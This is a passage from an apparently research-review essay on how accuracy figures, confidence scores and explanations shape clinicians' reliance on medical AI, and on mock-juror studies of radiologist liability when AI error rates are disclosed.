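Accuracy could also be reported for narrower types of case, defined by features of the patient or the image. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested short warnings about the types of case an AI handles badly. In the study, 225 online workers judged hotel reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. For each task, one group worked alone and a second saw the output of an AI described as 90% accurate. A third group also saw a warning on each case that belonged to one of two types the AI handled badly, such as a statement that the AI was 20% accurate for that type of review.

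Each participant judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, two of the five in the first weak group and one of the five in the second. Its true accuracy across all 30 was 73%, not 90%, because the researchers wanted enough errors to study.

Participants who saw the warnings were more accurate on the hotel reviews and the birds than people working alone. They were not more accurate on the satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. The warnings did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the three tasks compared with showing the AI's output without them.

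The warnings made a significant difference in only one of the six weak groups, two similar species of woodpecker that the AI usually confused. People working alone could tell them apart fairly well. People who saw only the AI's output did worse, but those who also saw the warning did no worse than people working alone. On the hotel reviews, the warnings did not help with either weak group. Cabrera and colleagues think that participants knew the AI was probably wrong but did not know whether to overrule it.

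Participants could have outscored the AI without reading the reviews. A review is either genuine or fake, so reversing the verdicts of an AI that is 20% accurate gives the right answer 80% of the time. Someone who reversed every verdict that came with a warning and accepted the rest would have been right on 26 of the 30 reviews, compared with 22 for someone who always followed the AI. Participants in every group averaged below 22, so even those who were warned about likely errors did not make full use of the warnings.

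Smaller differences between types of case may have no effect. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, asked 175 adults to tell similar animals apart and to judge which of two crowds was larger. Some questions came with a video stating the AI's accuracy on that type of image, with figures from 72% to 93%. How often people followed the AI did not correlate with the figure they saw.

This may have been reasonable. Participants working alone were right on about 59% of the animals and 72% of the crowds, so on average they had no reason to prefer their own answer for any type of image. A figure for a subgroup should change a decision only if it moves the AI's estimated accuracy from above the reader's own to below it, or the reverse.

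The AI was wrong on half the questions in the experiment because the researchers chose equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. Wrong advice lowered participants' accuracy by about 36 percentage points in both tasks. Participants who had watched the accuracy video followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it made errors that looked normal. But participants could sometimes choose whether to watch, so those who did may already have been more inclined to trust the AI.

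Clinicians already sort cases in this way. A breast radiologist quoted in *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, a Swedish survey, would trust an AI fairly well on easy cases but less when the breast tissue is difficult to assess. A published accuracy figure for dense breast tissue would let her check that impression. It is less certain to help her diagnose those patients, because she may find the same scans difficult, whereas the woodpecker warning worked on birds that people could identify without the AI.

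Error rates measured on small groups are also uncertain. To show with 95% confidence that an AI misses fewer than 1% of cancers, a developer must test it on about 300 cancers without a miss. At a prevalence of 1%, that takes about 30,000 screening scans. Showing the same for a group with one tenth of the cancers takes about 300,000 scans.

*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) shows this limit with real medical images. In collections of COVID-19 and skin images, its method could certify an overall severe-error rate of 5%, but it could not certify 1% in any of the three settings tested. With a correction for testing many groups at once, certification would have required more severe cases than the collections held, even if the AI had made no errors. A hospital may therefore have to choose between a reliable error rate for all patients and an unreliable one for the patients it most wants to know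 about.

### What a calibrated score can and cannot identify

A confidence score estimates how likely an individual output is to be correct. The next table shows 1,000 outputs from a hypothetical AI that is 90% accurate overall and perfectly calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the outputs with a score of 70% are correct.

| Confidence score | Outputs | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 495 | 5 |
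| 90% | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| 70% | 150 | 105 | 45 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |

The radiologist can use these scores to choose which outputs to recheck, which she cannot do with the overall 90%. If she rechecks the 200 outputs with scores of 60% or 70%, she will look at 65 of the 100 errors, whereas 200 outputs chosen at random would contain about 20. But 30 of the 300 outputs with a score of 90% are also wrong, and because all 300 have the same score, she needs evidence from the scans to find those errors.

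Whether the scores help her also depends on how well she reads the scans with AI scores below 90%. Suppose she is right on 80% of scans, whatever the AI's score. She should follow the AI when its score is 90% or 99% and keep her own answer otherwise. She would then be right on 765 of the 800 scans where she follows the AI and 160 of the other 200, or 92.5% overall. Suppose instead that the low-scoring scans are harder for her too, and she is right on 60% of them and 85% of the rest. Her own accuracy is still 80% overall, but the same strategy would make her right on only 88.5% of scans, which is worse than following the AI every time.

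Real scores are often less reliable than these. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that modern neural networks, the type of AI behind most image readers, tend to be poorly calibrated. Even a well-calibrated system can lose its calibration when it moves to a new hospital. For example, suppose that positive results with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time in a clinic with 30% prevalence. If the AI gives the same scores to the same kinds of scan in a screening programme with 1% prevalence, only about 18% of those positives will be right, although each will still have a score of 90%.

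A developer could use the scores to hide uncertain advice. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of AI that answers questions about medical images, suggests showing clinicians only recommendations above a chosen level of confidence. With the invented AI, a cut-off of 90% would remove 65 wrong outputs and 135 correct ones, and reduce the error rate of the remaining 800 to 4.4%. Clinicians would need to know that a missing recommendation means "uncertain" and not "normal", since the British mammogram readers missed more cancers when the AI displayed no prompt.

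Another option is a prediction set, a list of possible diagnoses that includes the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. A longer list shows that several diagnoses fit the evidence. At 90%, one list in ten still omits the right diagnosis, and the clinician cannot tell from the list when this has happened. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) adds that there is no single best way to act on such a set. A clinician can compare a calibrated probability with her own confidence, but a list of three diagnoses does not show how likely each one is.

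### Belief in the AI and willingness to follow it

People may not use even a good confidence score. Rechkemmer and Yin used the speed-dating task described earlier to combine all three kinds of information that a user might have about an AI's performance. Their 1,224 participants read that the AI was either 60% or 90% accurate. Each prediction came with a confidence score, which ranged from 50% to 80% for some participants and from 80% to 100% for others. After the first 20 of 40 dates, participants learned that the AI had been right on either 55% or 95% of those 20.

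Before this feedback, participants shown the high scores thought the predictions were more likely to be right. Among those whose AI would turn out to be 55% accurate, the difference was about 7 percentage points. But the high scores did not reliably make people follow the AI more.

The pattern was clearer in the second half, when everyone saw the same predictions, four of which were wrong. The table gives each effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the high and low groups divided by the typical spread among participants. A dash marks effects that Rechkemmer and Yin could not distinguish from zero.

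| What was higher | Belief that predictions were right | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 0.56 | – | – | – |
| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | – |
| Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Confidence scores had the largest effect on what people believed about the predictions, but only the accuracy figures affected how often people followed the predictions. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people see accuracy as a fact and confidence as the AI's own estimate. The effect on belief may also be partly due to how belief was measured, because participants saw the AI's confidence as a number between 0 and 1 and then had to rate the chance that the prediction was right on the same scale.

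The experiment is weak evidence on whether a score helps people choose between cases. No participant saw scores as far apart as 55% and 95%, so none had a strong contrast to act on. The scores also didn't match the feedback. Some participants learned that an AI with scores of at least 80% had been right on only 11 of 20 dates, and others learned that an AI with scores of at most 80% had been right on 19 of 20, so they had good reason to ignore the scores after that.

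People respond to confidence scores that vary from case to case. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, where 72 online workers predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI's scores were well calibrated, and the researchers chose equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%. Half of the participants saw the scores, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10".

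Participants who did not see the AI's confidence scores relied on the AI about equally often in every score band. Those who saw the scores relied on it more when the score was above 80%, and seemed to rely on it a little less when the score was below 60%. The same pattern appeared when participants had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI before seeing its prediction.

An overall accuracy figure cannot produce this selective reliance. If the scores were exactly calibrated, the AI would have been wrong on about 10 of each participant's 40 cases, and only one or two of those errors would have had a score above 80%. A participant who relied on the AI more when the score was above 80% would therefore accept very little extra wrong advice.

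Yet the scores did not make people's final answers more accurate. Alone, participants were right on 65% of cases and the AI on 75%, and the AI was at least slightly better in every confidence band. On the high-scoring cases, people mostly agreed with the AI already, so they had few answers to correct. On the low-scoring cases, they could do no better by relying on themselves, as in the second version of the radiologist's example. Zhang and colleagues expect scores to be more useful to experts who know things the AI does not. They could also have missed a modest improvement, because each version of the experiment had only nine people.

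Rechkemmer and Yin note that a score may have more influence when it is the only information about performance. That probably does not explain why the two experiments differ, because Zhang and colleagues also told participants how accurate the AI had been in practice. The wider range of scores within each person's cases seems a better explanation. But a wider range may not make scores influential in every task, since *AI, Take the Wheel* found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer in a question-answering game.

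Skill with numbers may matter too. In Suresh and colleagues' animal task, some videos showed the probabilities behind a prediction. For certain wrong outputs, these were very low and almost equal for the two animals, which should have been a warning. After watching, participants with better maths and logic skills overruled these outputs more often, and those with weaker skills less often. Only one of the five skill groups changed significantly, so this finding is tentative and needs further research.

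Confidence scores can also affect how confident people are in their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated this confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was not. A clinician who becomes more confident for this reason may be less inclined to look for errors in the AI's output.

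### Probabilities with and without an explanation

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 medical students 15 cases each and asked which of five drugs the patient should receive. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. Some saw one recommended drug, and others saw the AI's top two with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Half of each group also read an explanation. The AI was right on 73.4% of the cases in the test bank, while the students had scored 61.7% on similar questions.

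All the students read in the instructions that the AI's accuracy was above 70%. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding probabilities and explanations for people who already have an accuracy figure, and cannot show the effect of the figure itself.

The table gives the average share of the 100 points that students finally put on the correct drug:

| What students saw | AI right | AI wrong |
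|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| One drug and an explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| Two drugs with probabilities and an explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% |

When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered students' performance by 6.6 points if the students saw probabilities and by 3.1 points if they did not. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities, which should have encouraged caution, made the explanations more harmful. They suggest that a persuasive explanation makes an uncertain recommendation convincing.

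The evidence for this is weak. The 3.1-point loss was not significant, and the reported standard errors imply that the two losses could easily be equal. Students who saw probabilities also did better when the advice was wrong than those who saw one drug, both with an explanation (11.6% against 7.3%) and without one (18.2% against 10.4%). Their loss was larger partly because they scored higher without an explanation.

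Comparing the two groups without explanations is a better way to judge the effect of the probabilities. Students who saw the probabilities did about 8 points better when the AI was wrong and 3 points worse when it was right. Because the AI was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong, the gain and loss almost cancelled out, and overall accuracy was about 68% in both groups. This is consistent with the probabilities making students more reluctant to follow any advice, as a low stated accuracy seemed to do in face matching.

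Showing a second drug is another possible explanation. When the AI's first choice was wrong, its second may have been right, so these students sometimes saw the correct answer when the others did not. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show one drug with its probability, or two drugs without probabilities.

The confidence scores did little to distinguish the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. The AI was right on 74.4% of its high-confidence cases, which made up about half of the total, and this implies about 72% for the rest. A student who trusted the AI more when its confidence was high would have gained almost nothing. This makes the experiment a poor test of calibrated scores, though a realistic test of the percentages a language model may attach to its advice.

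Explanations did the most harm to students who had been right at first. When the AI wrongly contradicted these students, they ended with 36 points on the correct drug if they saw no explanation and 21 if they saw one. Explanations helped by a similar amount when students had been wrong at first and received correct advice, raising the points on the correct drug from 75 to 88. Explanations therefore raised RAIR and lowered RSR, much as cited sources seem to have done for the physicians answering dermatology questions.

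In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' answers improved when they saw the AI's prediction, but their confidence hardly changed. Reading an explanation afterwards made them more confident but no more accurate.

### Clinicians who see the AI's uncertainty

Recent studies of displayed uncertainty have started to include practising clinicians, but few measure whether the display helps them catch more errors. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* had nine physicians review an AI's outlines of diseased areas on MRI scans, with and without a display of its uncertainty. With the display, they rated their trust at 3.8 out of 5 instead of 3.2, and took 39 seconds per review instead of 45. The most junior doctors' trust rose from 2.8 to 3.7. The display may have saved time by directing doctors to the doubtful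 parts of an outline, or it may only have reassured them, in which case they may have missed errors they would otherwise have corrected. Trust ratings and review times aren't enough to tell which happened.

In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells with an AI's classification and an uncertainty score. They agreed with the AI in 12 of 30 responses where it was wrong, so uncertainty scores evidently do not prevent over-reliance. But every expert saw the scores, and they might have accepted even more of the errors without them.

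A figure given for an individual patient can be wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents read breast images with an estimate of the patient's cancer risk. They chose the right next step in 84% of assessments when the estimate was correct and in 67% when the researchers had deliberately made it wrong. Early-stage residents were affected most. A wrong estimate for one patient may mislead a doctor more than a wrong accuracy figure for the whole system, because it seems directly relevant to the patient she is assessing.

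*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* suggests adding confidence scores to protect young pathologists, the clinicians most at risk, but acknowledges that the scores' effect on training would need a long-term study. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may ignore uncertainty information that is too complex or doesn't fit well into their work, and treat each output as simply correct or incorrect.

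The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues took the AI's probabilities into account, but they became less accurate when those probabilities were in the middle range. The AI's predictions were uncertain there, so the radiologists should have relied on their own reading.

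## How disclosed error rates change jurors' judgment of radiologists

An AI's error rate can also matter if a patient is harmed and sues. A radiologist who expects a jury to blame her for dismissing a correct AI prompt has a reason to follow the AI apart from its accuracy. Jurors may blame her less if they learn how often the AI is wrong.

### A missed brain bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked 652 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and another 682 to judge one who had missed a lung cancer. According to *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025), participants answered one yes-or-no question, whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient.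 A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff.

Each participant read one of five versions of the case. Some versions also stated how often the AI's negative results are wrong (the FOR) or how often its positive results are (the FDR). The table gives the share of participants who sided with the plaintiff, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

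| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and its FOR is 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and its FDR is 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants sided with the plaintiff significantly more often when the AI had found the abnormality than in the version without AI (p = 0.01 for the bleed and 0.04 for the cancer). When the AI had missed it too, the difference from the version without AI was not significant in either case (p = 0.33 and 0.77), so sharing a mistake with the AI did not clearly help the radiologist's defense.

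In the brain bleed case, disclosing the 50% FDR lowered the share siding with the plaintiff by 24 points, to a level not significantly different from the version without AI. Disclosing the 1% FOR lowered it by 16 points. In the cancer case, the two rates lowered it by only 6 and 7 points. If the five groups were about equal in size, the differences in the cancer case could easily have arisen by chance, but those in the brain bleed case could not. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought the two diseases and their outcomes differed in severity.

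### Why a 50% error rate can excuse a miss

If half of an AI's positive results are wrong, a radiologist who never overrules one will report many bleeds that do not exist. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans and she correctly recognises 90% of the real bleeds and 90% of the false alarms:

| FDR | Real bleeds she dismisses | False alarms she dismisses | Share of her dismissals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
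| 50% | 5 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 10% |
| 5% | 9.5 of 95 | 4.5 of 5 | 68% |

The radiologist reads equally well in both rows. But when the FDR is 50%, she routinely overrules the AI and is usually right, whereas when it is 5%, most of her dismissals are misses. A juror who isn't given a figure may assume the FDR is close to 5%, or even that the AI never raises a false alarm.

The same 50% could also support the plaintiff, because an even chance of a bleed in a flagged patient is a strong reason to look again. The stakes were high in this case because doctors gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. The figure also does not show how carefully the radiologist examined this scan.

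Whether disclosure helps the defence presumably depends on the rate disclosed. An FDR of 5% might leave the radiologist worse off than no figure, because it would show jurors that the AI's warnings are usually correct. The study included only one value of each rate, so it did not test this.

### Why a 1% error rate also helped

The effect of the FOR is harder to explain. Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people tend to think AI is "magic" and gets everything right, and sympathise more with radiologists once they know it makes errors. This explanation fits the effect of the 50% FDR well. But jurors who believed the AI was almost infallible should have been more lenient once they read that it had also missed the abnormality, since even an excellent reader had failed to see it. They were not significantly more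 lenient, and a 1% error rate would have added little to what they already assumed.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest more broadly that mentioning the AI's imperfection makes jurors more forgiving of human errors of perception too. If so, the existence of an error rate matters more than its size. Alternatively, participants who read that the AI had missed a bleed may have assumed it was a poor system. Learning that 99% of its negative results are right would then suggest that the scan was unusually difficult and that a careful radiologist could also miss the bleed.

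Researchers could separate these explanations by disclosing an FOR of 10% to some jurors. If any reminder of imperfection works, 10% should help the radiologist at least as much as 1%. If jurors instead take a low rate as evidence of a difficult scan, 10% should help less. Researchers could also ask jurors beforehand how often they think the AI is wrong, because jurors' assumptions can't be inferred from their yes-or-no answers about duty of care. Jurors may already expect some errors, since adults in an earlier experiment guessed that an AI fact-checker would be right 70% of the time, though people may expect more of a medical AI.

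A 1% false omission rate can sound more impressive than it is, because at 1% prevalence even an AI that calls every scan normal would achieve it. Jurors would need to know the prevalence to judge whether the AI's agreement strongly supports the radiologist's reading.

The two rates seem to have made participants more lenient toward the radiologist whether or not the AI had found the abnormality. In the brain bleed case, participants who were not told the rates sided with the plaintiff 23 points more often when the AI had found the bleed than when it had missed it. Among those who were told, the gap was 15 points. In the cancer case, the gap was 15 points without the rates and 17 with them. With groups this size, neither change can be distinguished from chance. A radiologist who contradicts a correct AI may therefore fare worse than one whose AI made the same mistake, even if the jury hears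 both rates.

### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment with the brain bleed case, which the group published in March 2026. The AI correctly flagged the scan in both versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with the AI's result, and found no bleed either time.

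AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 74.7% of the 142 people who read about the single reading sided with the plaintiff, compared with 52.9% of the 140 who read about two readings. The 52.9% is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist with no AI in the first experiment. Reading the scan twice may therefore protect a radiologist about as well as disclosing the AI's error rate does, although no experiment has compared the two directly. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein points out that reading twice takes more time, and leaves it to each practice to decide whether the protection is worth it.

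Other researchers have found that people judge doctors more favourably when they follow an AI's advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described to participants a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. The doctor had given either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and an AI had recommended either that dose or the other one. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

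| Dose given | American lay people: AI recommended it / advised the other | German physicians: AI recommended it / advised the other |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 / 5.03 | 6.03 / 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 / 4.74 | 6.07 / 5.31 |

The 1,202 Americans rated the same treatment about 0.4 points higher when the AI had recommended it, whichever dose the doctor gave. The AI's support made a significant difference among the 248 German physicians only for the nonstandard dose, and among German lay people only for the standard dose. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American juries weigh testimony from experts hired by each side. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia and colleagues had earlier found that accepting AI advice reduced judged liability among 2,000 American adults. Both experiments support the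 idea of a penalty for overruling AI, but neither varied the AI's error rate, so they do not show that disclosing it would reduce the penalty.

### Mock jurors and real trials

Participants in these studies read a short story alone, and their judgments had no real consequences. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, which used a similar method, lists the lack of deliberation and of opposing arguments among its limitations. Both could greatly affect how jurors interpret an error rate. One juror might explain to the others that a 50% FDR means an even chance that a flagged bleed is real, or the plaintiff's expert might argue that the hospital's own rate is much lower than the developer's.

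*The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* argues that studies without deliberation are still useful because they show what jurors think before they deliberate. They are less useful for predicting verdicts. A plaintiff must also prove that the doctor's mistake caused the injury, and most malpractice cases settle before trial. An error rate might affect settlements if lawyers expect it to sway a jury, but nobody has measured that effect.

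Every case in Bernstein's experiments also involved a missed abnormality. None involved a radiologist who followed a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for a harmful biopsy, so it is unknown how disclosing a 50% FDR would affect jurors in such a case. They might fault the radiologist for following the AI too readily.

*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that the body handling negligence claims for the English NHS has received its first claims in which AI is a possible factor. The United States still has few precedents, according to Bettelheim (2026) in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. The American Medical Association wants laws that shield doctors when AI products harm patients and that make developers disclose performance data. In AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on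 the juror studies, says he expects basic knowledge of an AI's strengths and weaknesses to be relevant in court.

### Does fear of a lawsuit change how radiologists read?

In *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability*, legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021) argue that physicians will rely on AI more if using it shields them from lawsuits. The closest experimental evidence from radiologists comes from the 2023 chest X-ray study mentioned earlier, in which members of Bernstein's group varied whether a record of the AI's result would be kept.

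Six radiologists read the same 90 X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw results presented as coming from real AI systems, but the researchers had chosen the results and made 12 of the 90 wrong. In one of these sessions, the radiologists were to assume that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the hospital would delete them. One radiologist realized that the results didn't come from real AI systems, so the analysis includes only the other five.

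| Session | Unneeded CTs, 8 false alarms by the AI | Missed cancers, 4 misses by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI result deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |

Radiologists ordered significantly fewer unneeded scans when they thought the AI's result would disappear (p = 0.03). This would fit a worry about leaving a record of having contradicted the AI. But with five radiologists and eight false alarms, the difference was about two decisions out of 40. Wrong advice had a much larger effect than the record did, even though the radiologists knew in every AI session that the system's AUC was above 0.85.

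Fear of lawsuits explains the missed cancers less well. A radiologist worried about being sued has little reason to agree with an AI that wrongly calls a scan normal, since ordering a CT would protect her. Yet the radiologists also missed slightly more cancers when the AI's result would be kept on record. That difference was not significant (p = 0.13) and may be chance, or radiologists may dislike contradicting a recorded result, whether it is normal or abnormal.

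In a fourth session, the results stayed on file and the AI drew a box around each suspicious region. The rate of missed cancers fell to 20.7%, significantly lower than when results stayed on file without the boxes. However, this session always came last, so practice may have helped.

Some hospitals keep AI findings permanently on the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. Deleting the findings might make it easier for radiologists to disagree with them, but it would also remove the evidence a hospital needs to check how its staff use the AI. The opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?* instead recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice.

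Any fear of overruling AI may also fade with use. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation at an NHS hospital, some radiologists were at first slightly wary of disagreeing with software that sorts chest X-rays. They soon became comfortable overriding it and came to think liability would be no more of a problem than before. Baird, a co-author of the juror studies, however, believes that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests as a result.

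Disclosing error rates in court might change how radiologists read images, but this is only an inference. Radiologists would have to know that jurors will hear the figures, expect more lenient verdicts as a result, and be influenced by that expectation while reading. No experiment has tested all of these steps together.

If disclosure did reduce a radiologist's fear of lawsuits, it would probably raise the cancer risk at which she orders a CT. Suppose she considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad as an unneeded CT, and so orders one whenever the risk of cancer is above 5%. If fear of a lawsuit makes her treat a miss as 39 times as bad when the AI has flagged the scan, she will order a CT at any risk above 2.5%. Without that fear, she would no longer order CTs for flagged patients with risks between 2.5% and 5%. Among 100 such patients with an average risk of 4%, 96 would avoid an unneeded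 CT and 4 would have a cancer that she now misses. This is an improvement by her original weighing of the harms, but she would be no better at telling which patients have cancer.
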